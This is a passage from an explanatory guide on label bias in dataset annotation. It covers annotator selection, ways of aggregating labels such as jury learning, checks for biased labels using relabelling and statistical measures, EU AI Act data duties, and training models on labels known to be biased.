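Sap and colleagues then tested whether more context would change the labels. They took 1,351 tweets and collected five labels for each tweet in each of three conditions, using different annotators each time. One set of annotators saw only the text, another also saw the estimated dialect, and a third saw a note about the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, the share of "yes" answers was:

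| What annotators saw | Offensive to you? | Could be offensive to anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Text and dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Text and likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both notes significantly reduced "yes" answers to the second question, with the note about dialect cutting them by about a fifth. Only the note about race significantly affected whether annotators themselves were offended.

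However, the experiment tested more than the notes, because the instructions also told annotators that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and gave examples. About three quarters of the annotators were White, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Nobody established which tweets were truly offensive, so the study shows that the labels changed but not that they became more accurate.

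A team could also overcorrect. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) point out in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that making a system less sensitive to a dialect also gives its speakers less protection from abuse. A team that counted only false alarms would see only an improvement, so it also needs a set of messages that speakers of the dialect consider abusive, to check that annotators still catch them.

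Teams should therefore hide information that only identifies a person's group and supply information that changes what the material means. When labellers were asked whether a text could offend anyone, the note about dialect worked nearly as well as the note about race, so a team may not need to guess an author's race. A recruiter reading a British transcript benefits from knowing that 70% is a top mark in Britain but does not need the applicant's name.

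### Choosing who labels, and how many

Suppose 80% of Group B's annotators would call a particular comment hateful, but only 20% of Group A's would. Five annotators label it, and the majority decides. The result depends heavily on how many of the five come from Group B:

| Annotators from Group B | Chance that the majority says "hateful" |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 6% |
| 1 of 5 | 15% |
| 2 of 5 | 35% |
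| 3 of 5 | 65% |
| 4 of 5 | 85% |
| 5 of 5 | 94% |

If Group B is a fifth of the population, a representative panel of five has one member from Group B. The comment then has an 85% chance of being recorded as harmless, although most of Group B considers it hateful. A larger panel makes this outcome more likely. With 50 annotators, ten of them from Group B, on average about 16 would say "hateful", and the count would almost never reach the 26 needed for a majority. Recruiting a representative panel therefore does not protect a minority's view if the team takes a majority vote.

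The team can avoid this by reporting each group's answers separately, but then it needs enough annotators from each group. The margin of error around the 80% is about 18 percentage points with 20 annotators from Group B, and about 8 with 100. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion takes dozens or hundreds of annotators for every item. Few teams can afford that for a whole dataset, but they can have a large panel label a small sample to find out which kinds of item divide the groups. A prescriptive task needs fewer annotators because it isn't meant to measure opinion. Röttger and colleagues still recommend a varied group, since annotators use their own judgement wherever the guidelines are unclear.

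Choosing annotators by race, sex and age is not enough, because their beliefs and experience can also affect how they label. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, stated beliefs predicted labels much better than race did. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites a study in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with ordinary crowd workers about hate speech. It also cites one in which annotators from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets drew on their own lives and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students.

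Some of these people are hard to recruit for practical reasons. Munir and colleagues report that about 60% of potential annotators in emerging economies have only a smartphone, while most annotation software needs a desktop computer. Those who do take part may give the answer they think the client wants instead of their own, for fear of losing their pay.

Quality control can remove the annotators a team made an effort to recruit. Many projects drop annotators who often disagree with the rest, which excludes more people from a group that is outnumbered and sees the material differently. A team can detect this by comparing each group's share of the annotators hired with its share of the labels kept. A safer way to check that annotators are careful is to include some items with an obvious answer, such as a comment containing only the words "happy birthday".

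### Combining the labels

The most common method is a majority vote:

1. Collect several labels for each item.
2. Keep the most common label and discard the others.
3. Train the model on the labels that remain.

Majority voting is simple, and it works well when annotators make occasional careless mistakes, because the correct labels outvote the wrong ones. When annotators differ systematically, it can make the labels inconsistent. Davani and colleagues give the example of two sentences that contain the same phrase. If most of the annotators who read the first sentence find the phrase offensive, and most of those who read the second do not, the dataset will give similar sentences opposite labels.

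Davani and colleagues suggest keeping every label and predicting each annotator's answer separately:

1. A shared language model (in their case BERT, released in 2018) turns the text into a list of 768 numbers.
2. A small output layer for each annotator uses those numbers to predict that person's label.
3. During training, the software compares the predictions only with labels that exist, so nobody has to label everything.
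4. For a new text, the model predicts what every annotator would say, and the team combines the answers or reports them separately.

They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. With its 18 predictions combined by majority vote, the model scored 59.49 out of 100 on F1, a measure that balances false alarms against misses. A standard model trained on majority labels scored 57.32. Training took 22.3 minutes, compared with 20.5 for the standard model.

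The improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms. The share of flagged posts that were hateful according to the original majority rose from 50% to 59%, but the share of hateful posts the model caught fell from 69% to 60%. A platform that mainly wants to protect the targets of abuse might prefer the older model.

More usefully, the separate predictions show when people are likely to disagree. Davani and colleagues multiply the share of predicted "yes" answers by the share of "no" answers. If the 18 predictions split nine to nine, this gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest possible value. A split of seventeen to one gives about 0.05. The value averaged 0.170 when the model's final answer was wrong and 0.049 when it was right, so a team could send items with high values to human reviewers.

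The method works poorly for annotators who have labelled little. On an emotion dataset with 82 annotators, the model did worse than the standard one on four of the six emotions. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, it did better on four of the six, although the ranges of the results overlapped. Dropping annotators with few labels could remove much of a small group that joined late. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree instead of fitting a separate model for each person. Its models outperformed both majority voting and models of individual annotators, and needed fewer resources to train than the individual models.

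Predicting everyone's label does not protect a minority if the team takes a majority vote at the end. If two of the 18 annotators belong to Group B, they lose the vote just as they would have before training. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, address this by having the team choose whose predicted answers count:

1. Train a model to predict any annotator's rating from the text, the annotator's groups and an ID number for that person.
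2. Allocate the seats on a jury, for example six to Group A and six to Group B.
3. Draw annotators at random from the dataset to fill the seats, predict each one's rating and take the average.
4. Repeat this with many juries and report the median of their averages.

Suppose a comment counts as toxic if its average rating is above 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the model predicts a rating of 0.8 for Group A's annotators and 1.6 for Group B's. With nine jurors from Group A and three from Group B, the average is (9 × 0.8 + 3 × 1.6) / 12 = 1.0, so the comment is not toxic. Replacing one Group A juror with a fourth from Group B raises the average to about 1.07, which makes the comment toxic. Gordon and colleagues' software can search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision, so a team can see how much the decision depends on its choice of jurors.

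They trained the system on 107,620 comments, each rated by five of 17,280 annotators. A standard model's predictions differed from individual annotators' ratings by 0.90 points on average. The error was 1.12 points for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. The jury model reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62, and its overall error was 0.61. A version given the annotators' groups but not their ID numbers had an overall error of 0.81, so group membership alone provided less than a third of the improvement. This fits the finding by Orlikowski and colleagues that such models learn mostly about individuals.

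Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 moderators whose answers could be analysed designed juries in which people who were not White had 2.9 times the representation they had in the original dataset. Using these juries changed 14% of the model's decisions, though this does not show that the new decisions were better.

The main advantage of a jury is that the team has to state whose judgement it is using. A team can abuse the method by trying different juries until it gets the decisions it wants, so it should fix the jury's composition before seeing the results. The jurors are also simulated, so if the model wrongly predicts how Group B reacts to a new kind of insult, drawing more juries will repeat the mistake. The team can discover it only by collecting new labels from real people in Group B.

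### Training and reminding annotators

Bias training is unlikely to make these measures unnecessary. *Reducing implicit racial preferences* (2016) tested nine short interventions, one of them a sham, on 6,321 people. All nine lowered people's implicit preference scores immediately, but none had an effect when people were tested several hours to several days later. Because even the sham worked at first, a better score at the end of a training session is not evidence that anyone's attitudes have changed. An earlier comparison with the same main title found that only eight of 17 interventions worked even immediately. The ineffective ones included asking people to take another group's perspective or to consider egalitarian values.

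Annotators' behaviour matters more to a dataset than their scores on implicit bias tests. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The procedures' effects on implicit measures were often smaller than 0.30 standard deviations. At 0.30, the average person who had undergone a procedure would show less bias than about 62% of people who had not. The procedures generally produced only trivial changes in behaviour, and the meta-analysis found no sign that changes in implicit measures caused those changes in behaviour.

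These results do not rule out lasting change. In the University of Arkansas' *Research Examines the Link Between Unconscious Bias and Behavior*, Forscher said that "barely any" of the studies had tried to measure change over time. Most used a single short session. A longer programme might work better, but a company that buys one has little evidence that it will.

Training people to do the task itself is more promising. The detailed guidelines that Röttger and colleagues tested raised agreement without any attempt to change annotators' feelings about the groups in the texts. The notes about dialect also worked during labelling, so annotators did not have to remember a lesson from weeks before.

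Reminders make most sense where annotators' own opinions are likely to affect their labels. *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, by Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, proposed measuring this effect by asking crowd workers for their opinions on a topic and comparing these with their labels. The workers' task was to identify biased statements. In a 2019 follow-up, the same researchers reported that workers with strong opinions tended to give biased labels. A team could use this comparison to find the topics that need a reminder or a clearer rule.

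Draws, Rieger and colleagues warn in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* that cognitive biases go unnoticed unless someone specifically checks for them. The company can test a reminder by showing it to a random half of its recruiters and giving all of them pairs of equally good applications with names that suggest different groups. If the gap between those groups is no smaller among recruiters who saw the reminder, the reminder isn't working. Repeating the test a month later would show whether any effect lasts.

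### Using language models to label or to suggest labels

Many teams now have a language model suggest each label and pay people to check it. This is faster, but Munir and colleagues warn that people are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. If the model marks Group B down slightly, human approval may make the model's scores look more trustworthy without making them fairer.

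Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied how people check suggestions in an experiment with 2,784 participants. Each participant looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and decided whether a figure supposedly extracted by an AI system was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so that they could control the errors. They varied three things at random:

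- **Effort.** Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They accepted more wrong suggestions than the others did, but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy did not suffer (68%, against 66% for the others).
- **First impressions.** The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how participants handled the other seven.
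- **Pay.** Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy.

Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Some participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation a week earlier. Those with favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions, and sceptics were more accurate. A team that recruits only AI enthusiasts may therefore get less careful checking.

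The kind of error mattered even more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke a definition in the instructions. A biased score probably resembles the last kind, since it looks plausible and a reviewer has to think about the standard to notice it. This is an extrapolation, because participants checked tables rather than judging people. Everyone in the experiment also saw suggestions, so the results cannot show how well people would have done without them.

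A team can test whether the model's suggestions bias its labels by hiding them on a random share of items. If the gap in scores between Group A and Group B is larger where recruiters saw a suggestion, the model is adding bias. Measuring agreement between recruiters will not reveal this, since a shared suggestion can lead them all to the same mistake. Asking recruiters for their own score before showing them the model's would also preserve an independent judgement, though it saves less time than showing the suggestion first.

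Having a model do all the labelling removes differences between annotators, but may introduce one bias throughout the dataset. If five people each mislabel 20% of items and their errors are independent, a majority vote reduces the error rate to about 6%. If a model with the same error rate labels each item five times and repeats its mistakes, the error rate stays at 20%, and the team may mistake the perfect agreement for accuracy.

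Asking a model to answer as different people does not reliably solve this. Personas made little difference to the labels of the small model that Giorgi and colleagues tested. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, had more success with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. They had the models judge 1,200 texts about six groups, both as a member of the group concerned and as a member of a majority group. For example, the models judged texts about Muslims as a Muslim and as a Catholic. With simple personas, the in-group version was more accurate for all six groups. It missed less hate but, except in texts about Jewish people, raised more false alarms.

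A persona can therefore change how readily a model labels text as hateful, sometimes in the direction a team would expect. But Gajewska and colleagues measured accuracy against labels from crowd workers, not specifically from members of each targeted group, so their result does not show that a model with the Muslim persona labels texts as Muslims would. Before a team uses a model in place of annotators from Group B, it should have members of Group B label a sample and compare their labels with the model's, separately for items about each group.

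## Checking a finished dataset for biased labels

Even a company that labels its data carefully will want to check whether the finished labels are wrong more often for Group B than for Group A. The usual way to check a model is to train it on part of the data and compare the groups' error rates on the rest. This does not reveal label bias, because the same people labelled both parts.

### Why an ordinary test misses the bias

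Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, 500 of them qualified. The recruiters recorded all 500 in Group A as qualified, but they recorded 100 of the 500 in Group B as unqualified. The company then trains a model that reproduces the recorded labels exactly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly qualified | 500 | 500 |
| Recorded as qualified | 500 | 400 |
| Model's true positive rate, by the records | 500 / 500 = 100% | 400 / 400 = 100% |
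| Model's true positive rate, in truth | 500 / 500 = 100% | 400 / 500 = 80% |

The model matches the records perfectly and satisfies equal opportunity when measured against them, but it rejects 100 qualified people from Group B. A model that accepted those 100 people would score worse, because each acceptance would contradict the records. A team that chose the model with the best test score would therefore choose the biased one.

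In the records, 50% of Group A and 40% of Group B received a positive label. But the records would look the same if Group B really had only 400 qualified applicants and the recruiters had made no mistakes. The company needs information from outside the labels to tell the two situations apart.

In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading biased test labels can be. Segmentation means marking which pixels of an image belong to an object, as when a doctor outlines a tumour. The researchers took 30,000 face photographs with outlines and shrank the outlines for some of the women, but none of the men, to imitate annotators who draw too tightly for one group. They then scored a model from 0 to 100 by how closely its outlines overlapped with the correct ones.

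| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Apparent gap between men and women | Real gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

A team that could test only against the altered outlines would see only the apparent gap. That gap was twice the real one in the first case and just over half of it in the second. As the labels got worse, the model appeared slightly fairer even though the real gap tripled. Parikh and colleagues call this the "biased ruler effect".

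### Labelling a sample again

The most direct check is to have new reviewers label a random sample without seeing the recorded labels or anything that reveals the applicants' group. In the example, recruiters recorded 600 people in Group B as unqualified, and 100 of them are qualified. If the company draws 200 of the 600 at random, accurate reviewers should find about 33 qualified people. The company can then work out how many the recruiters overlooked in total:

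- Share overlooked in the sample: 33 / 200 = 16.5%
- 95% confidence interval: 16.5% ± 1.96 × √(0.165 × 0.835 / 200), or 11.4% to 21.6%
- Number overlooked among all 600: about 99, and probably between 68 and 130
- The model's true positive rate in Group B: 400 / (400 + 99) = 80%, and probably between 75% and 85%

The sample covers a third of the 600, so the interval for these applicants is slightly narrower, at 74 to 124. Two hundred applications are enough to show that the 100% in the test results is wrong. With only 50, the interval for the share overlooked would be about 6% to 27%.

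The company should also have the reviewers label 200 of Group A's recorded negatives, to measure the reviewers' own mistakes. If they wrongly approve 5% of unqualified people, they will approve about 10 of the 200 from Group A, although the recruiters overlooked nobody there. In Group B they will approve about 42 instead of 33. Without the sample from Group A, the company would blame the recruiters for the reviewers' errors. The calculation also assumes that the 400 people recorded as qualified in Group B really are, so the reviewers should label some of those as well. Mixing them in also helps because reviewers who know that every application was once rejected may look for reasons to agree with the rejections.

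A more serious problem arises if the reviewers share the recruiters' bias, especially if they overlook the same people. Suppose the reviewers also miss a fifth of Group B's qualified applicants, but not the same fifth. They will find about 27 of the 33, and the company will estimate that the recruiters overlooked 80 people instead of 100, which is a tolerable error. But if the recruiters overlooked 100 graduates of one unfamiliar university, and the reviewers also distrust that university, they will find nobody and the labels will appear correct. Hiding names does not prevent this, because the university is part of the application. It also does not help if recruiters and reviewers follow the same unfair rule, such as rewarding unpaid internships.

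The company's choice of reviewers can also affect the result when nobody is biased against a group. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat a label as a measurement that can go wrong for several reasons, as survey researchers treat an answer to a questionnaire. In their model, the chance of a correct label depends on the item's difficulty, the annotator's lasting habits, and passing circumstances such as tiredness. They applied the model to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had labelled whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first and explained their answers. Two months later, the same four people judged all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were.

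The judges accepted labels about 90% of the time (odds of 9.57 to 1), but some were consistently stricter than others. The researchers estimated that a judge one standard deviation stricter than average would accept about 76% of typical labels, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient than average would accept 97%. The study had only four judges, so the size of this spread is uncertain. Even so, the company has good reason to divide its sample among several reviewers and give each of them the same mix of Group A and Group B.

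The study also suggests that the original recruiters should not recheck their own work. The odds that an annotator departed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on clear ones, though this figure is partly circular because the researchers used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous items. Yet annotators were less likely to reject their own earlier labels on ambiguous items than on clear ones. People seem to find their own reading of an unclear case convincing, even when others disagree.

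When Chew and colleagues assume one true label for each item, they take it from the annotators' consensus, so a bias that all the annotators shared would not count as an error. The company needs reviewers who might disagree with the recruiters, and it can look for such disagreement by comparing reviewers from different groups.

### Comparing the labels with later outcomes

A company that doesn't trust anyone's judgement of an application can check how the people it hired performed, but this won't show whether recruiters overlooked qualified applicants. Suppose that, from each group, it hired 100 people whom the recruiters had recorded as qualified, and 90 of them passed their first year. The equal pass rates make the recruiters seem equally accurate for both groups, but the rates would be the same whether the recruiters had overlooked 100 qualified people in Group B or none, because the company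 never hired the people they overlooked.

This is called the selective labels problem, in which a past decision determines whose outcome anyone can observe. A bank faces it too, because it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. In hiring, outcomes can reveal people whom the recruiters overrated, but bias against Group B mostly causes recruiters to underrate people.

Outcomes can still reveal some kinds of bias. If recruiters demand more of Group B, the people they accept from it should do better in the job than those they accept from Group A. Economists use this comparison to look for discrimination, but averages can mislead. Suppose recruiters accept anyone in Group A with at least a 60% chance of succeeding, but require at least 70% from Group B. Of 100 people accepted from Group A, 80 have a 95% chance and 20 have a 60% chance. Of 100 accepted from Group B,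 20 have a 95% chance and 80 have a 70% chance. On average, 88 of those accepted from Group A will succeed, compared with 75 from Group B, even though recruiters held Group B to the higher standard.

- Group A: 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% = 88%
- Group B: 0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 70% = 75%

Group B faces a higher standard, but its members still do worse on average because fewer of them are excellent. A fair comparison would look only at the people from each group who were just barely accepted, but a company seldom knows who they were.

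Differences between recruiters can help reveal biased labels. Suppose a company assigns applications to recruiters at random. A strict recruiter accepts 30% of Group B's applicants, and 90% of those she accepts succeed. A lenient one accepts 40%, and 88% of those succeed. If the lenient recruiter accepts everyone the strict one would, plus some others, the success rate of those others is (0.40 × 88% − 0.30 × 90%) / 0.10, or 82%. The strict recruiter is therefore rejecting people who would mostly succeed. If the same calculation for Group A gave 60%, she would be holding Group B to a higher standard. The method requires many hires, and it provides no information about applicants whom even the most lenient recruiter rejects.

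The company has to create an outcome for the rejected applicants. It could invite a random sample of them to take a paid skills test and score the tests without knowing who took them. The best applicants may have found other jobs and be less likely to come, which would make the recruiters look more accurate than they were. A supervisor's rating may contain the same bias as the label. An automatically marked test leaves less room for that bias, provided it measures something the job requires.

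### Statistical signs that need no new labels

New labels and tests cost money, so a team may first want to know whether a dataset's existing labels look biased. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) propose a measure called separation difference in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, which a team can calculate from those labels.

The team trains an ordinary model on part of the data and has it score the rest. It then takes pairs of people, one with a positive recorded label and one with a negative label, and counts how often the model gives the positive one the higher score. There are four ways to form the pairs:

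| Positive from | Negative from | Positive scores higher (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Group B | 90% |
| Group B | Group A | 76% |
| Group A | Group A | 85% |
| Group B | Group B | 79% |

The difference between the groups is 0.90 − 0.76 = 0.14 for pairs that cross groups and 0.85 − 0.79 = 0.06 for pairs within one group. Separation difference is the average of the two, here 0.10. A positive value means that the model is better at picking out Group A's positives than the other group's.

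Label bias against Group B should raise this figure for two reasons. When recruiters record good Group B applicants as unqualified, the group's negatives include people whose applications look just like those of its positives, so the model has difficulty separating them. If the model can also identify members of Group B, it learns to give the whole group lower scores, and some of the group's positives fall below Group A's negatives.

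Ceccon and colleagues tested the measure by changing positive labels to negative in the disadvantaged group. The measure rose as they changed more labels but barely moved when they removed members of the group or added proxies. On Compas, a well-known dataset on reoffending among American defendants, the rise was hardly noticeable.

The researchers acknowledge two limits of the measure. They give no threshold above which a value is worrying, so the measure is useful mainly for comparing datasets. It may also be impossible to distinguish biased labels from accurate labels of groups that really differ. For example, they report considerable label bias between married and unmarried people in census data labeled by whether a person earns more than $50,000. About 45% of the married people earned that much, compared with 7% of the others. These labels record incomes, not opinions of merit, so the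 high value probably comes from a real difference between the groups.

Parikh and colleagues adapted another method, confident learning, which picks out individual labels that are probably wrong. Applied to job applications, it works like this:

1. Divide the dataset into five parts. Train a model on four of them, have it predict the labels in the fifth, and repeat until every application has a prediction from a model that did not see its label.
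2. Set a threshold for each label. For "qualified", this is the average probability of being qualified that the models gave to people whom recruiters recorded as qualified.
3. Flag every application where the prediction passes the threshold for one label and the recruiters recorded the other.
4. Compare the share of flagged applications in Group A and Group B, and count how many flags point in each direction.

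In the face photographs, the method flagged the equivalent of about 3% of the outlined area for men, regardless of how many of the women's outlines the researchers had shrunk. For women, the figure was 3.1% with no outlines shrunk, 9.3% with a quarter shrunk and 15.0% with half shrunk. The method also correctly identified the outlines as too small. But when the researchers shrank every woman's outline, the signal weakened because the models had learned tight outlines as the norm for women.

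The method would also be better at finding inconsistent bias than consistent bias in job applications. If recruiters overlooked a fifth of Group B's qualified applicants more or less at random, the models would learn from the other four fifths that such applicants are usually qualified, and would flag the mistakes. But the models would flag nothing if the recruiters always marked down graduates of one women's college, because they would learn that rule from the labels.

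A flag can also mean that the model is wrong or that the case is hard. In one collection of skin images with no artificial changes, the method flagged 27.2% of the images from patients with darker skin and 13.9% of those from patients with lighter skin. The images of darker skin may have been outlined less carefully, or they may be harder to outline. Parikh and colleagues therefore recommend treating flags as signs of possible bias and confirming them with a small set of reliable labels. Flagged applications are a good place to look for mistakes, but they are not typical, so the company still needs a random sample to estimate how many mistakes the dataset contains.

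### How much biased labels matter

A team with a limited budget may have to choose between checking labels and collecting more data from Group B. Ceccon and colleagues compared label bias with underrepresentation by creating each problem in seven datasets. To create label bias, they changed a share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. To create underrepresentation, they removed a share of the group's members. They changed only the data used to develop the models and tested the models on unaltered data. They repeated each experiment ten times.

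The main outcome was the equal opportunity gap, which is the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's. On Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census, a simple model that predicted high incomes had a gap of 0.08 between men and women. Changing a fifth of the high-earning women's labels raised it to 0.21. Removing four fifths of the women from the training data raised it only to 0.09, and the researchers had to remove every woman to reach 0.21 this way.

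The table gives the results for all the datasets. Its last column shows how well a separate model could identify a person's group from the other features, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task and disadvantaged group | Original gap | 20% of positive labels changed | 80% of group removed | Strength of proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| Income, unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
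| Chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Local crime rates, areas not classed as White | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Skin conditions, darker skin | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Credit, people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| Reoffending, Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Employment, people who are not White | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.68 |

Changing a fifth of the labels produced a statistically significant increase in four of the eight comparisons: the two on income, the one on chest X-rays and the one on skin conditions. Removing 80% of the group produced no significant increase in any comparison. When the researchers changed all of the group's positive labels, the gap between men and women reached 0.55 on income and 0.48 on chest X-rays.

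Proxies explain much of the difference between datasets. A model can hold women to a higher standard only if its inputs indicate who they are. In the income data, other features predict a person's sex with high accuracy even after the engineers delete it, so the model learns the biased labels as a rule about women. In the employment data, the proxies are too weak for the model to link the changed labels to one group. It gives fewer positive labels overall, and the true positive rate falls in both groups. The gap stays small, but the errors can still do harm. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies from the income data one at a time, changing labels had less and less effect on the gap.

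Biased labels can also make a model more sensitive to group membership. Parikh and colleagues found that as they shrank more of the outlines of women's faces, the model's internal representations of men and women moved further apart. The model's task was only to outline faces, but recognising women helped it predict what the annotators had drawn.

Ceccon and colleagues warn against concluding from these results that companies can ignore underrepresentation. In most of these datasets, the same features probably predict the outcome for both groups, so a model can learn about women from data on men. This would not hold for speech recognition if the two groups had different accents. The original labels may also have contained biases that the experiment could not measure.

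When a fifth of the labels were changed, six of the eight comparisons showed a smaller gap with the disadvantaged group left out of the training data than with it included, although several of the differences were tiny. The researchers recommend giving testing priority over training when carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups is scarce. The résumé company would therefore use its relabelled applications as a test set to measure a model's true error rate. Training on the remaining labels, with weights or constraints to offset the bias, is a separate task.

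### What the law and the standards require

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this checking compulsory for providers of "high-risk" systems, which include software that filters job applications. Article 10 requires them to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate any they find. The article also covers how they label the data, and their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A provider that treats a recruiter's score as a measure of ability would have to justify doing so.

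The article recommends paying particular attention where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. For example, if a company hires only people whom its résumé screener passes and later retrains the screener on their performance, the screener's decisions determine whose outcomes it learns from.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duty to examine data for bias is otherwise unchanged. A system in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

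The same regulation added a permission that already applies. To compare groups, a team has to know who belongs to them, but European law normally restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. *Art. 4a AI Act* allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must record why they needed the data, keep it secure, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. They can still use blind relabelling, since reviewers should not see applicants' groups anyway. The company should save the results of its checks separately, because it will eventually have to delete the group data. Companies that only use a high-risk system, and providers of other systems, have the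 same permission but no duty to look for bias.

The Act does not explain how to examine a dataset or how much bias is acceptable. Technical standards are meant to fill this gap, and a provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month. The standard on bias is still a draft. In its listing for the November draft, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the German standards body DIN describes the scope as including bias in any data used "to build or assess" a system, so the standard should cover test labels as well as training labels.

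Until that standard is final, companies can use older guidance. CEN/CENELEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023) is the European edition of a 2021 report by the international standards body ISO. It describes ways to measure bias at every stage from data collection to use, and its list of human biases includes implicit bias, in-group bias and out-group homogeneity bias. CEN/CENELEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) describes ways to reduce bias. *Standardised bias?*, an article about the European standards bodies, points out that neither document is a full standard. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary guide in 2022 that divides bias into systemic, statistical and human kinds, and classes implicit bias as human.

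A useful record for the résumé company would state how many positive labels each group received, what a positive label was supposed to mean, who assigned the labels and what they could see. It would also describe the blind relabelling, including how the company chose the reviewers and the sample, and report that the recruiters overlooked between 68 and 130 qualified people in Group B, allowing for the margin of error. The company should call this label bias rather than implicit bias, even though the guidance uses both terms, because the labels do not show whether the recruiters intended it.

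## Training a model on labels known to be biased

Suppose the résumé company has learned from the blind relabelling that its recruiters overlooked about 100 of Group B's 500 qualified applicants. Relabelling every application would cost too much, but the company can still train on the old labels if it adjusts the training to offset the bias. Every method for doing this assumes something about how the recruiters went wrong and what the true labels look like.

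### How much bias an ordinary model can absorb

A model trained only for accuracy can tolerate some label bias, then fail abruptly as the bias increases. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, show this with a model of labelling in which the best possible classifier accepts everyone above the correct cut-off for their group. Even then, a share *η* of the people above the cut-off are unqualified, and the same share of those below it are qualified. Recruiters label Group A correctly but record each qualified member of Group B as unqualified with probability *v*, regardless of what is in the application.

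If *η* is 20%, then 80 of every 100 Group B applicants above the cut-off are qualified. Their recorded labels depend on *v*:

| Share overlooked (*v*) | Recorded as qualified | Recorded as unqualified | Most accurate decision by the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | Accept |
| 0.2 | 64 | 36 | Accept |
| 0.375 | 50 | 50 | Either |
| 0.5 | 40 | 60 | Reject |

The tipping point is (1 − *η*)(1 − *v*) = 1/2, or *v* = 0.375. Most Group B labels below the cut-off are already negative. Once *v* exceeds 0.375, most of those above it are negative too, so the model that best matches the recorded labels rejects everyone in Group B, provided it knows applicants' groups or can infer them from proxies.

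The company's recruiters overlooked a fifth of the qualified applicants in Group B. That is below the tipping point, but the model would still do some harm, because real applicants do not fall into two blocks of 80% and 20%. An applicant in Group B with a 60% chance of being qualified has only a 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% chance of a positive label. This is below the 50% cutoff, so the model rejects her while accepting an applicant from Group A with the same chance of being qualified. The model turns down everyone in Group B whose true chance of being qualified is between 50% and 62.5%.

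### Which fairness constraints help

The company could choose the most accurate model that also satisfies equal opportunity, measured on the recorded labels. An earlier example showed that a biased model can pass this test, but the constraint helps here because the recruiters in Blum and Stangl's model overlook qualified people at random. The qualified people they recognise are therefore a representative sample of all qualified people in Group B, so the best classifier has equal true positive rates for both groups even when measured on the biased labels. A model that rejects everyone in Group B has a true positive rate of zero there, so the constraint would force it to reject everyone in Group A as well.

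Suppose the groups are the same size and *v* is 0.5. For every 100 people above the cut-off in Group A, rejecting them all causes 80 errors instead of 20. For every 100 in Group B, rejecting them appears to cause 40 errors instead of 60. The loss of 60 outweighs the apparent gain of 20, so training keeps the right classifier. If Group B makes up a share *r* of the data, the general condition for avoiding total rejection is:

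(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*[(1 − *η*)(1 − 2*v*) − *η*] > 0

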